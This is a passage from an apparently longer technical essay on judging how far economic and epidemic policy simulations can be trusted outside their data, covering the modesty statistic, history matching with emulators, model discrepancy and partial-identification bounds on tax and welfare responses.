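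The number of histories in the data that match a policy falls quickly as the policy gets longer, because the weights multiply over time. If a government had a 50% chance of choosing a certain tax rate each year, independently of other years, about one ten-year history in 1,024 would have that rate throughout. Governments also rarely set tax rates at random, so economists often can't calculate the old rule's probabilities.

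### The modesty statistic

Existing measures compare policies. *Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) compares a policy's projected effects with the usual effects of past policy surprises. Because of the Lucas critique, Leeper and Zha wanted to know when a central bank could change course without making people rethink how it behaves.

Let ε₁ to ε_K be the surprises needed to produce a proposed policy over K months, in standard deviations, and let C_s be the effect of a one-standard-deviation surprise after s months. For each outcome, such as output or prices,

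modesty statistic = (C₀ε_K + C₁ε_(K−1) + … + C_(K−1)ε₁) / √(C₀² + C₁² + … + C_(K−1)²)

The numerator is the projected effect at the end of the K months, and the denominator is its usual standard deviation. Leeper and Zha treat a ratio with an absolute value near 2 or above as a warning.

They tested the statistic in a simulated economy whose central bank switches between two regimes, with money growth of about 3 or 13 percent a year. The public sees how fast money grows but not which regime is in force. The table gives results four years after starting in the regime with slow money growth. The belief effect, also in standard deviations, is the part of the change caused by people revising their view of the regime.

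| Surprise increase in money growth | Statistic, output | Statistic, prices | Belief effect, output | Belief effect, prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 of a standard deviation for 48 months | 3.45 | 4.53 | −3.50 | 0.86 |
| 1/3 of a standard deviation for 48 months | 1.61 | 2.07 | −0.63 | 0.16 |
| 8 standard deviations for 4 months | 0.22 | 5.34 | −0.17 | 0.04 |

The first and last rows add up to the same total increase. Under the small, persistent increase, the probability the public assigned to the slow-growth regime fell from 98 to 4 percent, and a model that ignored this change of belief would have been badly wrong about output. The large, brief increase convinced people almost at once that the regime had changed, but they returned to their old belief once it ended. The small, persistent change was therefore less safe than the large, brief one for forecasts two or more years ahead, although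 the brief one also had large effects on beliefs in the first few months.

The statistic also gives false alarms. It was 5.34 for prices under the brief increase, although the belief effect on prices was negligible. When Leeper and Zha based the two regimes on US data, with money growth of 6.4 and 9.4 percent, the statistic for output was 3.32 under the persistent increase, which had almost no belief effect. They describe a large value as a necessary but not sufficient sign of trouble. A small value can also mislead if the public already doubts the current regime.

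One application to real data examines a hypothetical policy in which the Federal Reserve kept its interest rate at 8.20 percent for four years from September 1990. The statistic is −7.09 for output and 6.69 for unemployment, because the Fed would have had to hold the rate steady while economic conditions warranted cuts. Keeping the rate constant can therefore be an extreme policy. By contrast, when the rate rises by three quarters of a percentage point over the following four months, the statistic is no further from zero than −1.49 for any outcome. That increase still raised the estimated chance of a recession in 1991 to 53 percent, from 27 percent under the path the Fed actually took.

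The statistic uses a linear model, so it could give the same score to an interest rate cut from 6 to 4 percent and a cut from 1 to −1 percent. It therefore can't detect the zero lower bound.

Harrison extended the method to promises about future interest rates, where people learn the whole path at once. He combined several outcomes into one number:

M = d′ Ω⁻¹ d

Here d lists the changes in the forecasts caused by the promise, and Ω contains their usual variances and covariances. If the outcomes are uncorrelated, M is the sum of their squared modesty statistics. For three outcomes, values of M above 7.81 should occur 5 percent of the time. Three uncorrelated outcomes that are each 1.7 standard deviations from normal give an M of 8.67, so the promise is unusual even though no single outcome reaches 2 standard deviations.

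Harrison fitted his model to US data from 1984 to 2008 and found that many of the simulations behind the forward guidance puzzle fail this test. He also calculated the closest interest rate path that passes, which was often very similar to the original path but had much smaller effects. Some of this reduction follows from the method, because a path can pass only if its effects are not unusual.

### Spanning by observed shocks

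A modest policy is one whose effect on beliefs a modeller can probably ignore. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, proposed a condition under which data can also account for the change in expectations. They assume that people respond to the interest rate path they expect, whatever the reason for it, and that all responses are linear. A new rule then has the same effect as a set of announced departures from the old rule that produces the same expected path. If researchers have measured the effects of enough different departures, called policy shocks, they can combine those effects to reproduce the effect of the new rule, and the observed shocks are said to span the rule.

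Suppose researchers have observed one shock that lowered the expected rate by 1 point this quarter and half a point next quarter, and another that lowered it by half a point next quarter and 1 point the quarter after. Added together, the two shocks give a one-point cut for three quarters. If the proposed rule cuts the rate by one point for four quarters, the best combination matches the first three and leaves the fourth quarter's one-point cut as an error, because neither shock moved the expected rate that far ahead.

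A five-year path measured in quarters could require 20 different shocks, but McKay and Wolf had two well-known shock series. In the 2022 working version of their paper, they use least squares to choose the combination that comes closest to satisfying the new rule in every period. The remaining error measures how far the rule lies from the evidence. For the economy's response to an investment shock, the two series were enough to come close to several rules, including one that targets total spending, but not to a rule that holds the interest rate fixed.

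*Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals* (Caravello, McKay and Wolf, 2026) finds that the known shocks mostly change interest rates for a short time. It uses structural models only to fill in the effects of longer changes. The models changed the answer little for two of its three questions, one about post-war business cycles and one about the Great Recession without a lower bound on interest rates.

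The third question was what the Fed could have done about inflation after the summer of 2021. Inflation was likely to last, so the effects of long-lasting policies mattered much more here. In standard models, the Fed could have lowered inflation with almost no short-run loss of output by promising higher rates. In models where firms pay less attention to the distant future when they set prices, such promises hardly worked. Both kinds of model matched the evidence on short-lived rate changes. Replacing a single typical household with many different ones made little difference, but this is weak evidence that the promise would have worked, because both versions assume that firms look far ahead.

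Spanning compares the shapes of policy paths and ignores their size. Under the linearity assumption, a five-point cut has twenty times the effect of a quarter-point cut with the same timing, so measuring the smaller cut is enough. In the Great Recession exercise, the prescribed rates fall well below zero. The method treats them as close to the evidence, although banks pass on less of a cut once deposit rates reach zero. McKay and Wolf also say that the approach is poorly suited to changes in the long-run inflation target.

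### Which variables to measure

For a tax or an interest rate, a modeller should at least measure the policy's settings, the conditions it leads to and how long it lasts.

Tax settings should be recorded as effective rates, not statutory ones. A modeller who records only the statutory rate of 92 percent for 1952 would make an 80 percent tax without loopholes look much closer to the evidence than it is.

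The simulator has to predict the conditions under the policy, such as incomes, inflation or unemployment, so the distance depends on the model whose reliability is in question. Under an 80 percent tax, for example, the fading and fourth curves lead to very different incomes. The modeller can run the policy through every model that fits the data and report the largest distance.

Duration is the easiest dimension to overlook, because a long policy can have a familiar setting in every year. Suppose past spells of a 45 percent tax lasted between one and eight years, and a planner proposes thirty. The proposal is 22 years longer than the longest spell, which is 3.1 times the 7-year width of the observed range. On a logarithmic scale, it is only 0.64 widths beyond the range. The logarithmic scale is reasonable if people adjust mostly in the first few years, for example by changing when they take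 their pay. It makes the policy look closer to the evidence than it is if the main response is slow, such as a change in the jobs people train for.

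## Emulators, history matching and model discrepancy

Distance measures show how far a policy lies from the data, but not how wrong its predicted outcome could be. Part of that error comes from calibration, which usually keeps only the best-fitting parameter setting, although others may fit almost as well. In particle physics, Iskauskas, Knobbe and colleagues (2026) warn in *Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching* that relying on a single best fit can make predictions for new conditions look too certain.

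A modeller could instead keep every parameter setting consistent with the data and run the new policy under each one. The main obstacle is computing time, since a detailed simulator may take minutes or hours per run and there can be millions of settings to check.

### A fast stand-in for a slow simulator

An emulator is a statistical approximation of a simulator, built from a small number of runs. The most common kind is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar outputs.

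Suppose a simulator has one parameter, the elasticity e, and returns the percentage by which income falls when the tax rate rises from 25 to 45 percent. It follows the constant curve from the three-curve example, but each run takes a day. Before any runs, the modeller guesses a fall of 14 percent, with a standard deviation of 8 points. A run at e = 0.25 then returns 7.5 percent. If c is the assumed correlation between the output at that setting and the output at another one, the emulator gives

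prediction = 14 + c × (7.5 − 14)

standard deviation = 8 × √(1 − c²)

At e = 0.35, close to the run, c might be 0.95. The prediction is then 7.8 percent with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, while the simulator would return 10.3 percent. At e = 0.9, c might be 0.1. The prediction is then 13.4 percent with a standard deviation of 8.0 points, almost the same as the guess before any runs. With more runs, the formula combines all of them, and the uncertainty shrinks wherever the runs are close together.

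Emulators take very little time to evaluate. *Emulation and History Matching using the hmer Package* (Iskauskas, Vernon and colleagues, 2022) reports emulators 100 to 10 billion times faster than their simulators.

The assumption that outputs change smoothly can fail. Kimpton, Challenor and Salter (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Agent Based Models*, emulated a simulation of wolves and sheep whose output is the time until the wolves die out. At some settings the wolves never die out, so this time doesn't exist. They first fitted a separate model to find the settings where extinction happens, then emulated the extinction time only there. A tax simulator in which people start to use a tax arrangement at a 60 percent tax rate would need similar treatment, because a smooth emulator would blur the jump.

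### Ruling out settings

History matching uses emulators to discard the settings that cannot reproduce the data. It works in rounds, called waves:

1. Choose a few dozen settings, spread widely over the possible values, and run the simulator at each.
2. Fit an emulator to the results.
3. Use the emulator to calculate the implausibility of a very large number of settings.
4. Discard every setting with an implausibility above about 3.
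5. Run the simulator at new settings inside the remaining region, fit a more accurate emulator there, and repeat.

The implausibility of a setting is

|observation − emulator's prediction| / √(emulator variance + measurement variance + discrepancy variance)

The last term describes model discrepancy, the gap between simulator and reality that remains at the best setting. The cutoff of 3 comes from Friedrich Pukelsheim's theorem that any continuous distribution with a single peak has at least 95 percent of its probability within three standard deviations of the mean. When there are several observations, modellers usually take the largest implausibility.

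In the tax example, suppose researchers measured a fall in income of 7.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. After several runs, the emulator predicts a fall of 11.7 percent at e = 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the modeller assumes no model discrepancy, the implausibility is 4.2 / √(0.25 + 1), or about 3.8, so the modeller rules out e = 0.4. Once further waves make the emulator's error negligible, elasticities from 0.15 to 0.36 remain.

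A surviving setting may fit poorly and have a low implausibility only because the emulator is still uncertain there, which is a reason to run the simulator nearby. The modeller can stop when the emulator's variance is small compared with the variances of the observation error and the model discrepancy, since further waves would then rule out almost no more settings.

Sometimes history matching rules out every setting, which means the simulator conflicts with the observations. Many other calibration methods would still return an answer in that case. But history matching detects a conflict only when it shows up in the data used for the matching, so all the curves in the three-curve example would pass.

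### The Covasim study

In *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching*, O'Gara, Kerr and colleagues (2025) applied history matching to Covasim, a Covid-19 simulator that governments used during the pandemic. They simulated King County, which includes Seattle, with 225,000 agents representing 2.25 million residents. Four parameters were uncertain: the chance of transmission per contact, the drop in transmission at work and in the community after 23 March 2020, the corresponding drop in long-term care homes, and how much more likely people with symptoms were to get a test.

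Dividing each parameter's range into 40 values gave 2,560,000 settings. At about 30 seconds a run, trying every setting once in the simulator would have taken almost two and a half years, but emulators covered them all in minutes. Each wave used 50 settings, with 20 or 25 runs at each because the simulator includes chance events. The data were counts of diagnoses, deaths and active infections on selected dates.

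| Wave | Cutoff | Settings left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 184,974 | 7.23% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 142,813 | 5.58% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 54,848 | 2.14% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 21,114 | 0.82% |

The study needed 5,300 runs in total, while the original calibration of Covasim needed more than 100,000, or nearly 35 days of computing. Some of the reduction in the last two waves comes from the stricter cutoffs rather than better emulators.

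O'Gara and colleagues set model discrepancy to zero because many earlier runs had matched the data. They also assumed no measurement error, so the denominator contained only the variance estimated from the simulator runs. They note that leaving out discrepancy rules out more settings. Matching data from one spring is weak support for assuming no discrepancy under an untried policy.

The assumption about measurement error also creates a problem for simulating policy. O'Gara and colleagues expected the testing parameter to account for any under-reporting of cases. They then simulated a policy of much more testing, contact tracing and quarantine from June 2020. If the testing parameter partly reflects unreported cases, it is a poor guide to the effect of more testing.

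### Running the policy under every surviving setting

To predict the effect of a policy outside the calibrated range, the modeller runs the simulator twice at each parameter setting that history matching has not ruled out, once with the new policy and once without, and records the difference. The smallest and largest differences show how much the predicted effect depends on parameters that the data leave uncertain.

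In Covasim, for example, a high chance of transmission fits the data if contacts at work and in the community became much safer after 23 March, and a lower chance fits the same data if their safety improved less. The two settings would probably give different predictions for reopening workplaces, because transmission could rise more under the first.

O'Gara and colleagues summarized the region by its mean and standard deviation, then used approximate Bayesian computation, a further calibration step, to draw settings that matched the data closely. They ran their policy under these settings rather than all 21,114, and it greatly reduced the spread, as in the original study. The simulated epidemic differed, though, with a sharp spike in infections after the stay-at-home order ended and a faster decline afterwards.

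Iskauskas, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Complex HPV Dynamics Using Emulation and History Matching*, looked at the spread directly. They used a simulator of human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer, with 33 uncertain parameters and 22 observed quantities. After 16 waves the surviving region was about 10⁻¹⁶ of the original volume. They ran the simulator at 500 surviving settings and recorded the change in yearly cancer cases from 2020 to 2030:

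| How the settings were found | Largest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the best fit, repeated | 4% | 1.7% |
| History matching, 500 settings simulated | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| History matching, 5,000 settings emulated | 7.5% | 5.8% |

The repeated search for a best fit found less than half of the full spread. The range in the last row is wider than in the second because extreme predictions tend to lie at the edges of the surviving region, and 500 points cannot cover the edges in 33 dimensions, where a box has more than eight billion corners. Searching for the extremes is much faster with an emulator of the final prediction than with the simulator.

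These figures are forecasts without any new policy. A policy's effect could vary less across settings, since a setting that predicts many cancers without a vaccine may also predict many with it. The effect could also vary more, if the policy depends on a parameter that hardly mattered before. The spread of the forecasts also doesn't show how likely each outcome is. About 56 percent of the simulated settings predicted a fall in cancers, but that share depends on which settings the researchers chose to simulate.

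In the tax example, history matching keeps elasticities between 0.15 and 0.36. With these, raising the rate from 45 to 80 percent increases revenue by 24–53 percent. The growing and fourth curves fit the same data, but their predictions fall outside that range. More precise data make the problem worse by narrowing the range. If the measurement's standard deviation falls from 1 point to 0.1, the range becomes 36–39 percent, and a planner would treat the gain as almost certain.

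### A confident and wrong extrapolation

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) showed the problem with a very simple machine. Someone puts in an amount of effort x, and the machine delivers an amount of work. The simulator assumes that work is proportional to effort, so work = β × x. The real machine loses some work to friction:

work = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

At very low effort, friction hardly matters, and the true value of β is 0.65. An analyst who ignores friction fits a straight line to noisy measurements. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) lists the estimates for effort between 0.1 and 4. The last two columns of the table extend each line to an effort of 6, where the machine's true output is 3.0.

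| Measurements | Estimated β (standard deviation) | Predicted work at effort 6 | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 (0.029) | 3.37 | 2.1 |
| 31 | 0.570 (0.017) | 3.42 | 4.1 |
| 91 | 0.571 (0.012) | 3.43 | 5.9 |

The prediction hardly changes as data accumulate, but its stated error shrinks. With unlimited data, the analyst would be certain of the wrong value of β, 0.565. A more recent study of the same machine, *Estimating systematic errors in Bayesian inversion using transport maps* (2025), also found that the straight-line model converges to a wrong value.

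The poor fit is also hard to see within the range of the data. The line with slope 0.565 stays within 0.1 of the true curve for efforts up to 4. At an effort of 20, it predicts 11.3, but the machine delivers 6.5.

Knowing the true β wouldn't help the analyst much. A slope of 0.65 predicts 3.9 units of work at an effort of 6, which is further from the truth than the fitted line's prediction, because the fitted slope already accounts for some of the friction.

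O'Hagan's figures suggest that a modeller can test a model by fitting it separately to different parts of the data. A parameter that is supposed to be constant should not depend on which part is used, but the best slope is 0.605 on efforts from 0.1 to 2 and 0.529 on efforts from 2 to 6. If the growing curve were true, the best constant elasticity would be 0.23 for tax rates from 25 to 35 percent and 0.27 for rates from 35 to 45 percent. The test depends on the quality of the data, and a difference that small would be difficult to detect.

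### Adding the discrepancy to the model

The usual remedy is to write the discrepancy into the equation:

observation = simulator at the chosen setting + discrepancy + measurement error

Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed in 2001 to treat the discrepancy as an unknown curve and estimate it with a Gaussian process. For the simple machine, this gives accurate predictions between the measurements, and more data improves them. The estimate of β becomes much less certain, which is more realistic, but it still misses 0.65.

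The method helps little outside the range of the data. The correlation with the measurements fades, as it does for an emulator far from its runs, and the estimated discrepancy returns to its starting guess of zero. The prediction is then the calibrated simulator's, with some extra uncertainty. For the simple machine, the interval at an effort of 6 is adequate, but more data from efforts below 4 don't improve it, and the prediction gets worse at higher efforts.

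The data cannot separate the model's output from the discrepancy, because for any β some discrepancy curve makes their sum fit perfectly. Unlimited measurements would reveal the machine's true output for inputs between 0 and 4, but not how much of it is due to β.

Outside knowledge can separate β from the discrepancy. O'Hagan assumed that the discrepancy is zero and flat at zero effort, and falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5, as someone who knows about friction would expect. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan found that only realistic assumptions of this kind recover the true β. Extrapolation also requires knowledge of how the discrepancy behaves outside the data, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

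The method in *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) requires the modeller to state only the average gap between simulator and reality, at the true parameter value, over some part of the data. For the simple machine, assuming an average gap of zero at low efforts brings the estimate closer to 0.65, and narrowing that range of efforts brings it closer still. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026), Li and Xiong extended this method and used it to predict how multilayer mirrors for chip-making machines behave at high temperatures. They report that its predictions were accurate far beyond the temperatures in their data and much better than those of existing calibration methods.

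This is the most encouraging result for extrapolation with a discrepancy term, but the mirrors follow the same physics at every temperature. A tax modeller could similarly assume that the simulator is right on average at low tax rates, where few people arrange their affairs to reduce their tax. That might give a better estimate of how much people want to work, but not of the tax rate at which they start to emigrate.

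In history matching, the modeller has to choose the discrepancy variance before ruling out any parameter values. Experts often supply it, as Garbuno-Inigo, DiazDelaO and Zuev (2020) note in *History matching with probabilistic emulators and active learning*. The *Discussion* of the subject in the documentation for mogp-emulator, an emulator package, describes a shortcut, which is to make the variance just large enough for good runs to match the data. This can give a variance of zero, so the shortcut is dangerous for a policy outside the calibrated range.

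A larger variance doesn't solve the problem either. With a discrepancy of 1 point in the tax example, as large as the measurement error, elasticities from 0.11 to 0.40 are not ruled out. The predicted revenue gain at 80 percent then lies between 18 and 60 percent, which still excludes the growing curve. As in the pandemic study's sensitivity test, the strength of the response varies but its shape does not.

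A better fix is to make the curve's shape a parameter too. Each of the four response curves becomes a straight line on a scale given by a power of 1/(1 − τ). The power runs from −1 for the fading curve to 2 for the fourth, and the constant curve is the limit as the power approaches 0. If the modeller lets the power vary over that range, the predicted effect of an 80 percent tax varies from a loss of 41 percent to a gain of 55 percent, even with the best-fitting strength for each shape.

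This spread represents the data much more fairly, but the modeller still chose where the family ends. A power of 3 also fits, staying within 0.9 percent of the constant curve between 25 and 45 percent, and it predicts a loss of 86 percent. Any limit on the power has to come from an argument about behaviour. Bounds that don't need a full simulator also start from such an argument.

### Emulators for new policies

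Economists have mostly used emulators to speed up calibration. In 2018 Francesco Lamperti, Andrea Roventini and Amir Sani trained decision trees to approximate two agent-based models, one of an asset market and one of economic growth, and used them to find parameter settings that gave realistic output. Later work replaced the trees with neural networks that learn from simulated runs which settings are likely given the data. Joel Dyer, Patrick Cannon, Doyne Farmer and Sebastian Schmon found that such networks worked well on economic models. These methods normally assume that the simulator is correct at some setting, and Cannon, Daniel Ward and Schmon found that the results can become very unreliable when that assumption fails.

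A planner may use an emulator to try thousands of policies, so the emulator has to predict what the simulator would return under each one. An emulator fitted only to runs under the old policy is itself extrapolating when it predicts the simulator's output under a new one, and it can be wrong even if the simulator models in detail how people respond.

Dyer and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with a method for training emulators they call interventionally consistent surrogates. The modeller lists the policies of interest and how likely each is to come up. The simulator runs under policies drawn from that list, and the training adjusts the emulator until its outputs match the simulator's under the corresponding policies. In their experiments with a simulated epidemic, emulators trained without policy changes misjudged the effects of interventions and could lead a policymaker to a worse choice.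 Emulators trained with the new method stayed close to the simulator.

The emulator matches the simulator on average over the listed policies, but a planner will tend to find the policies for which the emulator is too optimistic. The modeller should therefore run the simulator itself at the policy the planner picks, add that run to the training data, and repeat the search until the emulator and simulator agree. This takes only computing time, but it cannot reveal a mistake in the simulator.

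## Bounds on responses to unprecedented policies

A modeller can also set the simulator aside and report every effect that is consistent with the data and a few stated assumptions that he or she is willing to defend. Economists call this partial identification. A quantity is identified if unlimited data would determine its value, and partially identified if unlimited data would only narrow it to a range.

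### An 80 percent tax without a response curve

In the three-curve example the data stop at a tax rate of 45 percent. If a planner proposes 80 percent,

revenue at 80% / revenue at 45% = (0.80 / 0.45) × (income at 80% / income at 45%)

The new tax rate is 1.78 times the old one, but the ratio of new to old income is unknown. If the modeller assumes only that income doesn't rise with the tax, that ratio lies between 0 and 1, and revenue changes by between −100 and +78 percent.

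To narrow this range, the modeller has to limit how strongly people respond. Let e be the average elasticity of taxable income between the two rates. The share that people keep falls from 55 to 20 cents on the dollar, so the ratio of incomes is (0.20 / 0.55)^e. If e lies between 0.1 and 1, revenue changes by between −35 and +61 percent:

- e = 0.1: 1.78 × 0.364^0.1 = 1.61
- e = 1: 1.78 × 0.364 = 0.65

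The limits of 0.1 and 1 are a judgement. Most estimates for past reforms fall between them, but Goolsbee's estimate for 1964 was 0.02. The fourth curve fits the data, but the assumption excludes it because its average elasticity over this gap is 1.09. If it is the true curve, revenue falls by 41 percent and the bounds are wrong.

### Breakdown values

The range from −35 to +61 percent includes zero, so the modeller can't say whether revenue would rise. But it is possible to work out how strong the response would have to be for the gain to vanish, by setting the revenue ratio to 1:

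e = ln(0.80 / 0.45) / ln(0.55 / 0.20) = 0.575 / 1.012 = 0.57

The tax increase raises revenue as long as the elasticity over the gap stays below about 0.57, compared with 0.25 inside the calibrated range. This threshold is a breakdown value, the point at which an assumption becomes so weak that a conclusion no longer follows. The growing curve's average elasticity of 0.50 is only just below the threshold.

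The same calculation for other tax rates gives:

| New tax rate | Revenue change if e is between 0.1 and 1 | Breakdown value of e |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1% to +10% | 1.11 |
| 55% | 0% to +20% | 1.00 |
| 60% | −3% to +29% | 0.90 |
| 70% | −15% to +46% | 0.73 |
| 80% | −35% to +61% | 0.57 |

A conclusion often depends on several assumptions at once. Suppose some high earners emigrate, taking part of the taxable income with them. If e is 0.25 for the people who stay, the 80 percent tax still raises revenue until 28 percent of income has left. If e is 0.4, it raises revenue only until 16 percent has left. The line through all such pairs of e and the share of income that has left is called a breakdown frontier. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (Masten and Poirier, 2017) covers the statistics of estimating one.

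### Why theory doesn't fix the sign

Even the assumption that income doesn't rise with the tax can fail. *Identification of income–leisure preferences and evaluation of income tax policy* (Manski, 2014) stresses that standard economic theory doesn't predict whether people work more or less when taxes go up. A higher tax makes an hour of work pay less, which is a reason to work less, but it also makes people poorer, which is a reason to work more. For example, someone who needs 330 a week and wants nothing beyond that works 30 hours when an hour brings in 11 after tax, and 33 hours when a tax increase cuts this to 10.

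If working longer could raise people's income by up to a quarter, the widest range above would extend to +122 percent instead of +78 percent.

Most recent studies find that higher taxes reduce work, but Manski worries that this consensus comes from the studies' models, which usually assume that hours respond to pay in one direction only and that everyone in a broad demographic group responds in the same way. He notes that the opposite view prevailed early in the twentieth century, when Arthur Pigou and Frank Knight asserted that higher taxes make people work more.

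The simple worker modeled by Zheng and colleagues has this problem too. Its utility function assigns an extra coin the same value whether the worker is rich or poor, so becoming poorer never gives the worker a reason to work longer. The formula therefore guarantees that hours fall when the tax rises, regardless of the data.

*What is the general Welfare?* (2025) questions two more assumptions common in research on income tax: that people care only about their own situation, and that how much they value the option they choose doesn't depend on what else was on offer. Either may be false, for example when people consider a tax unfair.

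### What each assumption adds

Manski starts by assuming that people prefer more income and more leisure, which is sometimes enough to predict how they will respond to a policy. For example, a person might be able to earn $150,000 working full time or $75,000 working half time. The government taxes income at 15 percent up to $50,000 and 25 percent above that, and plans to replace this with a flat 20 percent tax.

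| | Take-home pay now | Under the flat tax |
|---|---|---|
| Full time | $117,500 | $120,000 |
| Half time | $61,250 | $60,000 |

If this person works full time before the flat tax, they have already turned down half-time work for $61,250. Under the flat tax, half-time work pays less and full-time work pays more, so they will stay full time. If they work half time before the flat tax, either choice is possible under it.

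The method has almost no power to bound responses to a plain tax increase. An 80 percent rate makes every amount of work pay less than it did at 45 percent, so a worker's past choice doesn't rule out any response to the new rate.

To show the effect of adding assumptions, Manski invented a population with wages roughly like those of American men in 2011 and gave each person preferences, so he knew how a tax change would affect revenue. The government taxes income at 20 percent up to $100,000 and 30 percent above that, and considers a flat 25 percent tax. The change would raise revenue per person from $7,652 to $9,211. The table gives the predictions of a researcher who doesn't know the preferences. Each row adds an assumption to the row above.

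| What the researcher uses | Predicted revenue per person |
|---|---|
| Wages only | $0 to $18,969 |
| Current working hours, and that people prefer more income and more leisure | $593 to $18,969 |
| People in the same broad wage group have the same mix of preferences | $3,744 to $14,149 |
| Everyone's utility function belongs to one standard family | $6,883 to $10,444 |
| Within each wage group, everyone is equally willing to trade income for leisure | No prediction, because the data contradict the assumption |

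For the middle row, a computer listed every ranking of the options consistent with more being better, 7,654 for the lower wage group and 4,000 for the higher. It then searched the mixes of rankings that reproduce the observed choices for those that yield the least and the most revenue.

Even the narrowest range runs from a 10 percent loss to a 36 percent gain, so the researcher couldn't say whether revenue would rise. The reform changes nobody's marginal rate by more than five points, so bounds can be wide even for mild policies. Published studies of labour supply have traditionally assumed even more uniformity than the last row does.

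These bounds assume that people choose what they prefer. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) points out that researchers who allow for mistakes face a severe identification problem, because they must infer both preferences and mistakes from the same choices.

### A welfare reform with two opposite responses

Bounds can be narrower when the data come from an experiment. *Bounding the Labor Supply Responses to a Randomized Welfare Experiment* (Kline and Tartari, 2015) studies Connecticut's Jobs First programme, which the state tested on randomly chosen single parents in the late 1990s. Under the old rules, welfare payments shrank gradually as a woman earned more. Under Jobs First, she kept the full payment until her earnings reached the federal poverty line, and then lost all of it. For a mother of two in 1997, the full payment was $543 a month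 and the poverty line was $1,111 a month. The programme also enforced work requirements more strictly.

Average earnings barely changed, so the results of a simulator calibrated to the average would suggest that people hardly respond to such a reform. Kline and Tartari asked how many women moved in each direction. Their model allows women to differ in any way, to lack job offers and to under-report their earnings. Its main restriction is that a woman whose old choice is as good as before either keeps it or switches to something the reform made more attractive.

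In the model, women who would have earned more than the poverty line without welfare can leave this group only by reducing their earnings and claiming the payment. The group was 28 percent smaller under Jobs First, so at least 28 percent of these women must have done this, or at least 20 percent after allowing for sampling error. The true share could be larger, because other women may have joined the group and offset some of the departures, and the data don't provide a useful upper limit.

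The reform also led 14 to 20 percent of the women who would otherwise not have worked to take a job. These results show, without assuming a formula for anyone's preferences, that some women took jobs and others cut their earnings. They don't show how many women would cut their earnings if the payment doubled, but a planner that proposes a larger payment with the same sudden cutoff can't reasonably assume that nobody would.

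### People who ignore small tax changes

The measured elasticity can be misleading if people don't adjust to small changes. In *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions*, Chetty (2009) assumes only that people won't tolerate losing more than some limit by not adjusting, and suggests 1 percent of their spending as a benchmark. He doesn't model why they don't adjust, which could be inattention or the difficulty of changing jobs.

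Mistakes in working hours cost surprisingly little. Someone whose income is off its best level by a proportion x loses about x² / (2e) of take-home pay. With e = 0.25, earning 5 percent too much costs only half a percent. If people tolerate a loss of δ, and may be off target both before and after a reform, then

|true e − measured e| × D ≤ 2 × √(2 × true e × δ)

where D is the change in the logarithm of the share kept after tax. Between tax rates of 25 and 45 percent, D is 0.31. With a measured elasticity of 0.25 and a tolerance of 1 percent, the true elasticity lies anywhere between 0.05 and 1.28. A tolerance of just 0.2 percent is enough to bring it up to the breakdown value of 0.57. These are the extreme cases, in which everyone errs in the direction that distorts the measurement most.

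People who ignore a small tax change won't ignore a huge one, which matters for a planner. If the elasticity is 0.25, a worker who doesn't react loses less than 0.1 percent of take-home pay when the tax rate rises from 35 to 40 percent, but about a fifth when it rises from 45 to 80 percent.

Chetty shows that the bounds tighten with the square of the size of the change, so a few large reforms are more informative than many small ones. He also combines 15 published estimates that seemed to disagree. The smallest tolerance that reconciles them gives an elasticity of 0.33, and with a tolerance of 1 percent, any single elasticity between 0.28 and 0.54 is consistent with all of them. If an elasticity in that range held at every rate, an 80 percent tax would raise between 3 and 34 percent more revenue than a 45 percent tax. After allowing for sampling error, the elasticity range widens to 0.23–0.61,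 which extends past the breakdown value.

Chetty cautions that the bounds hold only if the underlying model is right apart from these frictions. His model assumes a constant elasticity, so his method can't detect whether the growing curve is the correct one. The method corrects for people's reluctance to adjust but doesn't justify the extrapolation.

### The distribution that nobody observes

Structural models also contain assumptions about how people differ in ways that the data don't record, such as how much they would dislike moving abroad. Suppose 0.1 percent of high earners emigrate at a tax rate of 25 percent and 0.5 percent at 45 percent. Each person leaves once the tax saved exceeds a personal cost of moving. The share that leaves at 80 percent depends on how these costs are distributed:

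| Assumed distribution of moving costs | Share leaving at 25% | At 45% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Normal | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.7% |
| Logistic | 0.1% | 0.5% | 7.8% |

Modellers usually pick a distribution because it makes the calculations easy. Christensen and Connault (2019), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, note that theory offers little guidance on the choice and that predictions about new policies can be especially sensitive to it. Their method varies the distribution while keeping the rest of the model fixed. The researcher starts from the usual assumption, allows every distribution within a chosen statistical distance of it, and computes the smallest and largest predictions consistent with the data.

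When the distance is zero, the result is the ordinary prediction, such as 4.7 percent for the normal distribution. As the distance grows, the range approaches the bounds that need no assumption about the distribution, which are 0.5 to 100 percent in the emigration example.

The main difficulty is choosing the distance, since few people have an intuition for what a given statistical distance means. A modeller can avoid the choice by reporting the smallest distance at which the conclusion fails, which is again a breakdown value. The method also can't add a response that the model leaves out.

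### Changing a rule only where the bounds allow it

Bounds can also be used directly to search for a better policy. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, did this with a scoring system that helps judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, decide whom to release before trial. One part flags people as at risk of committing a violent crime if they have four points or more. A 30-year-old gets two points for a violent current offence, one for a pending charge and one for an earlier conviction.

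The system always applies the same rule, so nobody with three points ever received the flag. The data therefore contain no overlap between the existing rule and any other, which rules out the weighting methods that off-policy evaluation relies on. Many models of how people would behave under a different recommendation fit the 1,891 recorded cases equally well.

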